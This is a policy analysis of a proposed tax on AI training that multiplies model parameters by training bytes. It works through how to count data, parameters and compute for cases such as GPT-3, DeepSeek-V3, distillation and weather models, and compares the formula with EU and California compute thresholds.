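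The total is about $78 million after rounding. If the authority gave credit only for the model's size at the time, the third stage alone would cost about $1.16 billion, and all three would cost $1.28 billion, or 16 times as much. The developer would have added about 63 gigabytes of text for that money. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to test the finished model thoroughly or compare it with one trained from scratch, so nobody knows whether it was nearly as capable as its size suggests.

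### How often this would matter

Sources disagree about how common model growth is. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies rarely use it to train their models. Shravan calls it an "open secret" that many laboratories practice and few describe. The LongCat Team at Meituan, a large Chinese company, explains in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) how it stacked two copies of a 14-layer model to start one with 28 layers and 560 billion parameters.

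The tax could be charged on the parameters in use at each stage of training or on the model's final size throughout. For Meituan's model, the two methods would give nearly the same result, because the half-size model trained on only tens of billions of tokens before the full-size one trained on about 20 trillion. At Sammet and Wale's rate, the tax would be about $5.7 billion, and the methods would differ by about $7 million if the early stage used 50 billion tokens. If a developer doubled the model's size halfway through training, charging for the parameters in use would make the tax a quarter lower than charging for the final size.

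The hundredfold enlargement in the example is extreme. Mallik and colleagues enlarged language models by various factors, up to 1.2 billion parameters, and compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch. Doubling a model's size saved training most reliably. Beyond a certain factor, starting from scratch was at least as efficient. If that holds for much larger models, a developer who enlarges a model a hundredfold will still have to do most of the training at the larger size and pay for it, so it is reasonable to charge for the parameters in use. If someone finds a way to enlarge models drastically without much further training, this method would undercharge for those models.

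### A running total

The written formula matches the computing in the example only because there is no allowance. With an allowance of $100 million, the enlarged model's total fee falls from $140 million to $40 million and the credit falls from $127 million to $27 million, so the developer still owes $13 million. But all the training the developer has ever done on this model would incur only $14 million in fees, well inside the allowance, so the tax should be zero. The formula goes wrong because it calculates the credit as if the first 10 terabytes had gone through the large model and used up the allowance.

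Changes to the rate cause a similar problem. Sammet and Wale want the government to keep adjusting the rate, γ, as AI advances. Suppose the government doubles γ after GPT-3 has trained on 45 terabytes, and OpenAI then adds one more terabyte. If the authority applies the new rate to both terms, OpenAI owes $44 million. If it applies the old rate to the credit, OpenAI owes more than $1 billion, nearly all of it for training it has already paid tax on.

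A law could avoid both problems by keeping a running total for each model. For every stage, the authority would multiply the new data by the parameters and the rate at the time, and add the result to the total:

W = (P₁ × ΔD₁ × γ₁) + (P₂ × ΔD₂ × γ₂) + …

Total tax = max[W − A, 0]

The developer would owe this total minus the tax already paid on the model. The enlarged model would then owe $14 million without an allowance and nothing with one. A new rate would apply only to new training. The same sum could also handle a run that mixes text and images, which the original formula cannot do because it has only one γ. If two developers' final models were the same size and had trained on the same data, the developer whose model grew during training would owe less.

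The total would track the amount of computing only if ΔD also counted data again each time it passes through the model. Sammet and Wale define D as the size of the dataset, so a developer's 164 passes through the same text would count as one. But they also want records of how much data was put through the machines, which would count every pass.

### What counts as a new model

What counts as a new model determines whether a developer keeps adding to an old total or starts again at zero. Sammet and Wale foresee that a developer might change one parameter of a trained model and declare it new. In a network with billions of parameters, that change would barely affect performance. They compare the trick to "colorable imitation" in trademark law, where someone alters a mark slightly to pass it off as a different one.

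Under their rule, a model is new only if its starting parameters are all the same constant or if the developer assigned them at random by a process that others can understand. Any other model is a continuation, and its earlier data still counts.

This rule covers enlarged models regardless of how closely they resemble the originals. Mallik and colleagues, for example, multiply each parameter of the small model by 0.4, fill the added space with zeros and then add random noise to everything. Hardly any parameter keeps its old value, but the enlarged model's starting values still come partly from the small trained model, so the developer would have to declare the data used to train the small one.

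## Should the tax count bytes, parameters or computing operations?

The product formula uses the bytes of training data and the number of model parameters, and a developer could count either in several ways. The counting method can affect the bill more than the tax rate does. GPT-3's bill could be $1 billion or $13 million, depending on which bytes the law counts.

### Which bytes?

The 45 terabytes in Sammet and Wale's example match a figure in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, but that figure is the amount of text OpenAI downloaded from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before filtering. OpenAI then removed duplicates and pages that did not resemble good writing, which left 570 gigabytes, or about 1 percent. At Sammet and Wale's rate, a model with 175 billion parameters would owe about $13 million for 570 gigabytes.

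The 570 gigabytes also differ from what the model trained on. OpenAI equates them with about 400 billion tokens, or 1.4 bytes per token. The usual ratio is four, so the figure is probably for compressed files. Uncompressed, the text would fill about 1.6 terabytes. OpenAI mixed it with some smaller collections and stopped training after 300 billion tokens. The run covered Wikipedia about three times but left more than half of the filtered web text unused.

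| What the law counts for GPT-3 | Volume | Tax at the 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web text as downloaded, compressed | 45 terabytes | $1 billion |
| Web text after filtering, compressed | 570 gigabytes | $13 million |
| Web text after filtering, uncompressed | about 1.6 terabytes | $36 million |
| All text used in training, each passage counted once | about 0.96 terabytes | $21 million |
| All text used in training, repeats included | about 1.2 terabytes | $27 million |

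A tax on the raw download would charge OpenAI mostly for text it threw away. It would also give developers a reason to collect less and filter less, though some filtering protects the public. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting rules should not discourage protective filtering, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data.

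Counting compressed files would be just as arbitrary, since a developer could cut its tax by almost two-thirds by storing the same text in a smaller format. Images are even harder to measure. A three-megabyte photograph is already compressed, and software may shrink it before training to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150 kilobytes of color values. The file on disk is then 20 times larger than the data that reaches the model, so the law would have to specify which one to count.

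The tax also depends on whether repeated passes over the same data count. In an example from the European Commission, a model with 2.6 billion parameters goes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. The tax would be about $81,000 if the dataset were counted once and $13 million if every pass were counted. The lower figure makes sense if the tax is meant to compensate writers, because the developer used the same works however often it went over them. If the tax is meant to slow the training of powerful models, every pass should count, because each one takes the same computing and further adjusts the model, although later passes usually improve it less.

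### Data that a model generates

Some training data does not exist until training begins. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Suppose a developer has 100,000 mathematics problems of a kilobyte each and a model of GPT-3's size. The model writes 64 attempts at each problem, with an average length of 10,000 tokens, and the developer trains it on the best tenth of them. At Sammet and Wale's rate, the tax would be:

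- about $2,200 if the law counts only the problems, which come to 100 megabytes
- about $570,000 if it counts the attempts the developer used for training
- about $2.5 million if it also charges for the computing that went into writing all the attempts, including the rejected ones

The last figure assumes that generating a token takes a third as much computing as training on one, because generation only passes data forward through the model, without adjusting it.

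Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. To choose each move in its practice games, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations. Training on that move took only about 10¹¹ operations. A tax on collected data would have charged nothing for AlphaGo Zero, since it used no human games, and a tax on the data used in training would not have counted more than 99 percent of the computing.

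A count of bytes therefore leaves out more of the computing as developers do more reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, fine-tuning on example answers took about 1 percent as much computing as the main training run. For DeepSeek-R1, released six months later, training after the main run to improve the model's reasoning took about 20 percent of the total computing.

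### Which parameters?

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means all its parameters are active for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

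| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tax on total parameters | Tax on active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $5.0 billion | $0.28 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | 560 billion | 27 billion on average | about 20 trillion | $5.7 billion | $0.27 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

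These bills assume the 2023 rate, four bytes per token and no allowance. DeepSeek would owe over 50 percent more than Meta if the formula counted total parameters, although its training run used less than a tenth as much computing. If the formula counted active parameters, DeepSeek would owe less than a tenth as much as Meta, in line with the difference in computing.

The number of active parameters in Meituan's LongCat-Flash varies from token to token, between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion, because some of its experts do nothing. This lets the model use less computing on easy tokens. An authority that taxed active parameters would need the average over the training run, which only the developer can measure.

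One argument for counting all the parameters is that those inactive for one token are active for others and hold part of what the model has learned. DeepSeek also reported that its model did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, so a tax on active parameters would charge far less for a model that is at least as capable. But a tax on total parameters would charge DeepSeek $1.8 billion more than Meta for a model of similar ability, so total parameters don't measure capability well either. They also don't reflect how much training each parameter received. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that processes one token in twenty learns from only a twentieth of the data, but the formula multiplies its parameters by the whole dataset.

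Frozen parameters, which a developer leaves unchanged while training others, pose a similar problem. Erben and colleagues calculate that a frozen parameter still takes about four operations per token instead of six, because data passes through it in both directions even though it receives no correction. Suppose a dense model has 100 billion parameters and the developer trains 2 billion of them. Each token then takes 404 billion operations (6 × 2 billion + 4 × 98 billion), about two-thirds of the 600 billion that full training would take. For that computation, a tax on updated parameters would charge far too little, at 2 percent of the full amount, and a tax on all parameters would charge far too much, at 100 percent.

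### How the product formula becomes a compute tax

If the law counts active parameters and every token that goes through the model, the product formula turns into a tax on computing. Leaving out the allowance, the tax is

Tax = P × B × γ

where P is the number of active parameters, B the bytes processed and γ the type rate. The bytes are the number of tokens, D, times the bytes per token, b. Since training compute, C, is about 6 × P × D, the product P × D is C / 6, and so

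Tax = P × (b × D) × γ = (b × γ / 6) × C

For text at four bytes per token, the 2023 rate becomes about $8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ per operation, or $85 million for every 10²⁴ operations. Multiplying this rate by the last column of the table gives the same bills as the tax on active parameters. The $100 million allowance covers about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Commission uses the same relationship to decide which models count as general-purpose. It notes in its guidelines that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for model size and dataset size.

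A compute tax still differs from the byte-based formula in two ways. It taxes every operation at the same rate, whether the model is learning from text or from X-rays, unless the law sets several rates. It also doesn't depend on how many bytes each token represents. If two developers train models of the same size on the same text, the one who cuts it into longer tokens processes fewer of them, uses less computing and so would pay less compute tax. Both would pay the same under the byte-based formula. That formula would also charge more for some languages than for others, because the standard encoding for text uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi one.

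The equivalence also fails for some kinds of model. As Erben and colleagues point out, many image models apply the same small set of parameters repeatedly across different parts of a picture, so their computing depends on the size of the image and can be far greater than an estimate based on their parameter count. Very long texts also add work, because a language model compares each token with the others in the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. This gap of about 6 percent hardly matters to a regulator, but it changes the tax by about $220 million at the rate above.

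### Counting operations directly

The main advantage of taxing operations is that one number replaces a series of special rules. A formula based on parameters and bytes needs separate rules for repeated passes, inactive experts, frozen parameters and self-play, but each of these changes the number of operations in a definite way. The same is true of a model that grows during training. For text, the running total used to handle that case is proportional to the number of operations.

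Operations can also be counted without knowing anything about the model. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to use either the formula based on parameters and tokens or one based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieved. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and 50 percent utilization, training took about 10²³ operations.

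The weak point is the utilization rate, U, which Erben and colleagues find usually lies between 20 and 60 percent when developers train language models. A developer that had to guess could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. Another of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on a faster chip, suggests that this is a real danger. The Commission again assumes 50 percent utilization and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the other formula, a model that small would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens to need that many operations, three times as many tokens as in any of the other examples. Either the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or they spent much of the time on something other than training this model.

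When developers publish enough information for both methods, the results are usually closer. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. They want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 1 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.4 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is about 1.18 × 10²⁵.

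The hardware method counts every operation the chips performed, whatever the training technique, but cannot separate taxable work from other work on the same chips. The parameter method can assign operations to each stage of training, but developers have to reveal details of the model that they may regard as trade secrets, and they may leave out a stage. Because the two methods fail in different ways, requiring both would help an authority check a declaration as well as improve the estimate.

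The law would still have to define an operation. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and halving the number of digits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues generally agree, because two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well even if one used less precise numbers. They make an exception for models whose parameters are stored in about one bit each, because this arithmetic uses much less electricity. For these models, they suggest reducing the six operations per parameter and token to 0.16, which would cut the tax by 97 percent. But that adjustment is based on energy, so the tax would no longer be on operations. If the aim is to tax capability, the Commission's rule is better, at least until there is evidence that operations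 with such simple numbers produce much weaker models.

### How current law counts

Lawmakers in the EU and California have already had to decide what counts as training compute. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. By the estimates above, Llama 3.1 405B is over the EU's threshold but under California's, and DeepSeek-V3 is under both.

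California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching from decimal numbers to whole numbers. The total includes computing for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

The EU's threshold may change, and the Commission can revise it without a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although observers expected dozens of models to cross the threshold within months.

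The Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, use two definitions of training compute. For most general-purpose models, it is the computing that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model may pose systemic risk, however, developers must add up all the computing that contributed to its capabilities. Under this broader definition, a developer that generates 100 samples of text, trains on the best 10 and keeps the data private must count the computing for all 100. In the example of the mathematics problems, the narrower definition would give a tax of $570,000 and the broader one $2.5 million.

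Under the broader definition, developers need not count evaluations, failed experiments, AI-generated text that is already public, or research that helped only because people learned something from it. They also need not count the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Casper and colleagues argue that, as a general principle, a developer should count all the computing it uses on the way to the final system, whether or not that computing was strictly necessary, because developers will otherwise find ways to leave out large parts of their work. Erben and colleagues would count only computing that changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.

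| Computing spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data | counts, including discarded data | does not count if other models could use the data | counts |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | does not count | does not count | counts, unless the larger model was already openly available |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | does not count | does not count | counts |
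| Earlier models used to start a mixture-of-experts model | counts for all of them | counts for the largest only | counts, except for models already openly available |
| Training that only makes the model safer | counts | counts | does not count |

Casper and colleagues are more lenient than the others about openly available models and safety training. For example, they would exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests if the developer can show in an auditable report that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because it is often hard to tell safety training from training that improves capabilities. For a tax, their position seems stronger. An exemption would give developers a financial reason to label ordinary training as safety work, and it would save honest developers little. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common method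 of teaching a model human preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations for a 405-billion-parameter model. At the rate derived above, the tax on that would be about $41,000, compared with more than $3 billion for the original training.

### When someone else modifies the model

The guidelines also cover who is responsible when one company changes another company's model. The Commission treats the company making the changes as the provider of a new model if they take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model may pose systemic risk and 10²³ if it does not.

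This is a reasonable way to spare small companies from writing documentation for a model that is mostly someone else's, but as a tax rule it would exempt a very large amount of training. A company could further train Llama 3.1 405B using almost a third of the model's original computing, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, without owing any tax. At the rate above, the tax on that much computing would be about $1.1 billion.

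Casper and colleagues note that a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 instead had a second threshold for further development of a model it already covered. A tax does not need either rule, because it can charge each company for the operations that company adds, as the product formula does. Nobody then has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model can then nearly match the larger one at some tasks, with far less training than it would otherwise need. Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole in narrow accounting rules. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on the output of its more powerful model R1. News reports often quoted a $6 million budget for V3, which leaves out the cost of training R1.

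The choice of rule can make an enormous difference. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens of text, on which the developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters. At $85 million per 10²⁴ operations, the three steps would cost:

| Step | Operations | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10²³ | $20 million |
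| Writing the text | 8 × 10²³ | $68 million |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $3.05 billion |

The teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, so writing the text takes more than three times as much computing as training the student on it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is about 10²⁴ operations if the text stays private, well below the threshold of 10²⁵. Under Casper and colleagues' proposed principle, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁵, so the student has to meet the same requirements as its teacher.

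Counting the teacher's training toward the student's total suits a threshold, because a regulator wants to know whether a model is powerful enough to deserve attention, and the teacher's training is part of the reason the student is good. But a tax that counted this way would charge for the same work repeatedly. The developer in the example already owed $3.05 billion when it trained the teacher. If it then made five students and had to count the teacher's training for each, it would owe another $15 billion for operations its computers performed only once.

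A tax should therefore charge for each operation once, when it takes place. The developer would pay tax on training the teacher, writing the text and training the student, for a total of $3.1 billion however it divided the work between models. Leaving out the teacher creates the loophole that worries Casper and colleagues only if nobody paid tax on the teacher, for example because its developer trained it before the tax began or in a country without one.

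The same reasoning applies to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Casper and colleagues would not count the computing used to make them, partly because records of how developers made them are often unreliable. They would make an exception for a model that the same developer released within about the previous six months, so that the developer could not publish a half-finished model and then continue from a count of zero. Under a tax on each operation, the developer would already have paid for the half-finished model, and publishing it would bring no refund.

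Whether to tax failed experiments is a harder question. They produce no model that could harm anyone, which is a reason to exempt them. But while an experiment is running, its operations look the same as those of a successful run, and the developer decides afterward which runs to call failures. Taxing failed experiments would be simpler and fit the hardware method, but it would make research more expensive, including research into safer or more efficient training.

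### Why a tax needs stricter counting than a threshold

The existing rules allow large errors because a threshold only sorts models into two groups. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor activities out of their detailed records if these make up less than 20 percent of the total. They also point out that even mistaking a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for one of 4 × 10²⁵ matters little when thresholds differ by factors of ten.

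Under a tax, that mistake would double the bill. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 30 percent error would change the bill by almost $1 billion, and leaving out 20 percent of the operations would save the developer more than $600 million. If the law allowed any estimate within a range, every developer would have a reason to report the lowest one. A tax law could use the Commission's formulas, but it would have to prescribe a method, require that utilization be measured rather than assumed, and correct the bill after the training run.

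A tax on computing operations would also have to specify whether repeated calculations count, which hardly matters for a threshold. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Doing this throughout adds another forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to about eight. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, while Casper and colleagues would include them because the hardware performs them. If a tax included them, a developer with less memory could owe a third more than a competitor for an identical model. Excluding them is fairer, but the authority then could not simply tax every operation the chips performed.

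Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and for computing, since developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write text, which is expensive but takes no computing, or generate it cheaply with a model, which takes a lot. A compute tax would raise the cost of generating text but not of hiring writers. That could encourage developers to pay for more human work, which is not obviously bad, but it would also let a rich developer improve a model without paying more tax.

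The rules must also specify who receives the allowance. If every model has its own, a developer that trains a teacher model and five student models subtracts it six times. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of related models instead of individual ones, and they define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. If each developer, defined this way, had one yearly allowance, the authority would only need to know how many taxable operations the developer had performed that year, and would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

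## Which harmless systems would the formula still tax, and can rates by data type spare them?

Sammet and Wale tested their formula on one harmless project, the skin-cancer model, which has few parameters and little data. Many useful systems have few parameters but enormous datasets, or the reverse, and a few are enormous in both. The table shows the tax on six of them at the 2023 rate, with each dataset counted once and the allowance left out. The last column gives the bill under a compute tax at the equivalent rate of $85 million per 10²⁴ operations.

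| System | What it does | Parameters | Data | Product formula | Compute tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | forecasts the weather | 36.7 million | 54 terabytes | $250,000 | under $2 million |
| AlphaFold 2 | predicts the shapes of proteins | about 93 million | up to 2.6 terabytes | up to $31,000 | under $2 million |
| Aurora | forecasts weather, waves and air pollution | 1.3 billion | up to 1,268 terabytes | up to $209 million | under $2 million |
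| Evo 2 | reads and writes DNA sequences | 40 billion | 9.3 terabytes | $47 million | $190 million |
| Large recommendation system | ranks posts and advertisements | 12 trillion | 100 terabytes (assumed) | $152 billion | about $500 |
| Google's word-sequence counts (2007) | helps translate text | 300 billion, if counts are parameters | 10 terabytes | $381 million | under $1 |

The compute tax estimates for GraphCast, AlphaFold and Aurora are based on chips running at their full rated speed the whole time, so the real bills would be lower.

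### Systems that small size spares, and systems that it doesn't

Google's weather model GraphCast was trained on more data than the 45 terabytes attributed to GPT-3. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set covering 39 years of weather, with one snapshot of the globe every six hours. Each snapshot holds about 236 million values, such as the temperature and wind speed at 37 levels above a million points on the ground. At four bytes per value, a snapshot takes up 943 megabytes, and 57,000 of them fill about 54 terabytes. Under a flat fee per byte, Google would therefore pay more for GraphCast than OpenAI would for GPT-3. Under the product formula, Google would owe only $250,000, because GraphCast has almost 5,000 times fewer parameters than GPT-3. If the law counted repeated passes, a hundred passes through the data would raise the bill to $25 million,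 still well within an allowance of $100 million.

The tax on AlphaFold would be even lower. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on protein structures from a public archive. They then used the trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on both sets. If there were half a million structures at half a megabyte each, the tax would be about $3,000. The higher figure in the table also counts the databases that AlphaFold searches for related proteins, although most of their contents never pass through the model.

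The formula would tax Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft, heavily despite its small size. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) lists ten datasets, totaling 1,268 terabytes, that were used to train various versions of the model. A version trained on all ten would owe $209 million, or $109 million after the allowance. Training took only two and a half weeks on 32 chips, which would cost about $27,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Even after the allowance, the tax would be about 4,000 times that amount.

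The formula overcharges Aurora because it taxes every byte as if it took as much computing as a byte of text. A language model does a full round of calculations for about every four bytes. A weather model packs many measurements into each unit it processes, so it does far fewer calculations per byte. Aurora's 32 chips could have performed at most 1.5 × 10²² operations during training, and a compute tax on that many operations would be $1.3 million.

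Aurora is the sort of system that a tax on dangerous AI should leave alone. Bodnar and colleagues report that it predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than seven official forecasting centers. In 2023 it correctly predicted four days ahead that Typhoon Doksuri would hit the Philippines, when official forecasts had the storm passing near Taiwan. Microsoft could escape the tax by using the smallest version of Aurora, which has 117 million parameters and on which it would owe $19 million before the allowance and nothing after it. People in the path of a storm would then get a slightly worse forecast, since Bodnar and colleagues found that performance improves by about 6 percent with each tenfold increase in size.

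Of these systems, the formula would tax recommendation systems most heavily. They store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, post or product, so they can have a very large number of parameters. In 2021, engineers at Meta described training a system with 12 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as GPT-3. If such a system learned from 100 billion one-kilobyte examples, each recording what someone saw and whether they clicked on it, the tax would be $152 billion. People disagree about whether these systems are good for society, but nobody expects one to help build a weapon or escape human control.

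Each example uses only the embeddings of one user and a few items, plus a small network that all examples share. If these total 10 million parameters, a tax on active parameters would be about $127,000. Training would take 6 × 10⁷ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the compute tax would be about $500.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, is the only system in the table that would owe more than the $100 million allowance under a compute tax. It trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Each letter is stored in one byte but takes as much computing as a four-byte piece of text, so the compute tax is four times the tax under the product formula. Evo 2 is also the only one of the six systems that worries people who study catastrophic risks.

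### A minimum number of parameters

Sammet and Wale concede that their tax would fall on large models that are narrow or pose no risk. In an appendix, they suggest relieving small models by subtracting a fixed number of parameters, σ (sigma), before multiplying:

f₁(P) = max(0, P − σ)

If the minimum σ were 10 billion parameters, Aurora would owe nothing, however much weather data it used. GPT-3 would be taxed on 165 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, so its tax would fall by only 6 percent. Sammet and Wale also consider charging for every parameter once a model exceeds the minimum. A model with 10.1 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes would then owe $58 million, while one with 9.9 billion would owe nothing.

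The minimum would also exempt small language models that train for a very long time. A model with 9 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens would owe nothing instead of $165 million. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the public would bear the consequences of exempting it. The minimum wouldn't help recommendation systems, which have far more parameters than any plausible value of σ.

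### When does counting become training?

The formula would tax a plain word count little or not at all, but it could tax a much larger collection of counts heavily. In 2007, engineers at Google built a translation system from about 2 trillion tokens of text (in this case, whole words and punctuation marks). They stored counts for some 300 billion different sequences of up to five words, called n-grams. To judge whether a word was likely to come next, the program looked up how often it had followed the previous four words. If it had never followed them, the program tried the previous three and applied a fixed penalty.

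If each stored count is a parameter, and a token averages five bytes, the tax is

300 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² × 5 × $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ $381 million

The counting took very little computation by the standards of AI training. Each word adds one to at most five counts, so the whole text requires about 10¹³ additions. A compute tax on these would be less than a tenth of a cent. Even if every addition took a thousand other operations to find and store the right count, the tax would be under a dollar.

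There is no reason to fear that someone will build a powerful AI system this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences are possible, but a text of 2 trillion words can contain at most 2 trillion of them. The table of counts therefore has no entry for almost any new sequence, and the problem quickly worsens as sequences get longer. Neural networks can handle sentences they have never seen because they learn what similar words and phrases have in common.

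The obvious solution is to define a parameter as a number that training adjusts to reduce an error. Google's program never measured an error, so its counts would be exempt. However, training can also produce the same numbers as counting. Take a very simple model that ignores context and stores one probability, p, for each word, w. If the word appears c times in a text of N words, the usual measure of the model's total error is

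Error = −Σ c(w) × log p(w)

This is lowest when p(w) = c(w) / N, the word's share of the text. One developer could find these shares by counting and another by training, and the two finished files would be identical. The definition would tax only the second developer. That does little harm, because the model is equally weak either way and anyone who wanted it would make it by counting. But it means a tax inspector can't always tell from a finished model whether tax is due and may need to know how the developer made it.

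A workable law would need to include these rules:

- A parameter is a stored number that affects the model's output and that software has adjusted, in this run or an earlier one, to reduce a measured error or raise a score.
- Training is any process that makes such adjustments using data, including data that a model generates. Counting, sorting, searching and storing data are not training.
- For each piece of data, the tax counts only the parameters that take part in processing it.

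The words "or an earlier one" keep frozen parameters in the tax base, and "raise a score" covers reinforcement learning. The definition of training exempts the n-gram counts and the databases that AlphaFold searches. The last rule fixes the problem with embeddings. A compute tax would need only the definition of training, because the number of operations already depends on how many parameters are used.

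A drawback of this definition is that a developer could keep facts in a searchable library, train a smaller model to look them up, and pay tax only on the model. That seems acceptable, since a library can't do anything on its own, but the tax on some capable systems would be low relative to their abilities.

### Why should a byte of image cost less than a byte of text?

The type rate, γ, is the formula's other way of sparing harmless work. Sammet and Wale argue that the rate for images should be lower than the rate for text because images take up more bytes, but they don't say how much lower. One way to choose a rate is to make the tax reflect the computing. A common type of image model cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and treats each square as one token. A square has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 768 bytes, compared with about four bytes for a text token.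 An image byte therefore takes 192 times less computing than a text byte, and the rate should be 192 times lower:

γ(image) = γ(text) × 4 / 768 ≈ $6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ per parameter-byte

By the same method, the rate for DNA would be four times the rate for text, and the rate for Aurora's data would need to be at most 1/160 of the text rate. These rates would correct the distortion from counting bytes, but the government would need to work out a new one for each kind of data and each way of splitting it up. A compute tax gives the same result without separate rates for different data.

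Rates by data type would help only if some kinds of data made models more dangerous than others for the same amount of computing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer some support. The Commission singles out models that produce text or speech because they can use language "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and finds that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. By that reasoning, a model trained on text deserves a higher rate than one trained on photographs.

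However, the Commission is describing what a model produces, while a rate by data type depends on the data used to train it, and the two can differ. A transcription model takes in sound and produces text, and an image generator learns from pictures with captions. A rate for audio would charge the same for a minute of conversation whether the model was learning to transcribe speech, remove background noise or hold a conversation.

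### Mixed data and disputed data

Many models train on several kinds of data. The running total is fair to them because it taxes each kind at its own rate. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 8 terabytes of images and 2 terabytes of text. At the rates above, the tax is $25.4 million for the text and $0.5 million for the images. If the law instead taxed the whole dataset at the rate for whichever type made up most of it, the total would be less than $0.7 million. A developer could then avoid 97 percent of the tax by adding enough images to make up most of the dataset.

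Charging each part separately still requires someone to decide what each part is. A page of a book holds about 2,000 characters, which take up about 2,000 bytes as plain text. A compressed scan of the page might take up 50,000 bytes, but at a rate 192 times lower than the rate for text, the developer would pay as if it were 260 bytes of text. Lawmakers could define text to include pictures of text, but they would then have to decide whether that covers photographs of street signs and videos with subtitles. DNA sequences raise the opposite problem, since they could be taxed as text because they are usually stored as text files of the letters A, C, G and T.

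Tax authorities are used to arguments of this kind. In 1991, a British tribunal ruled that Jaffa Cakes were cakes, which were free of value-added tax, and not chocolate-covered biscuits, which were taxed. A biscuit maker can wait for a ruling and adjust its prices, but a developer that learns after a training run that its data belonged in another category may owe a hundred times what it expected.

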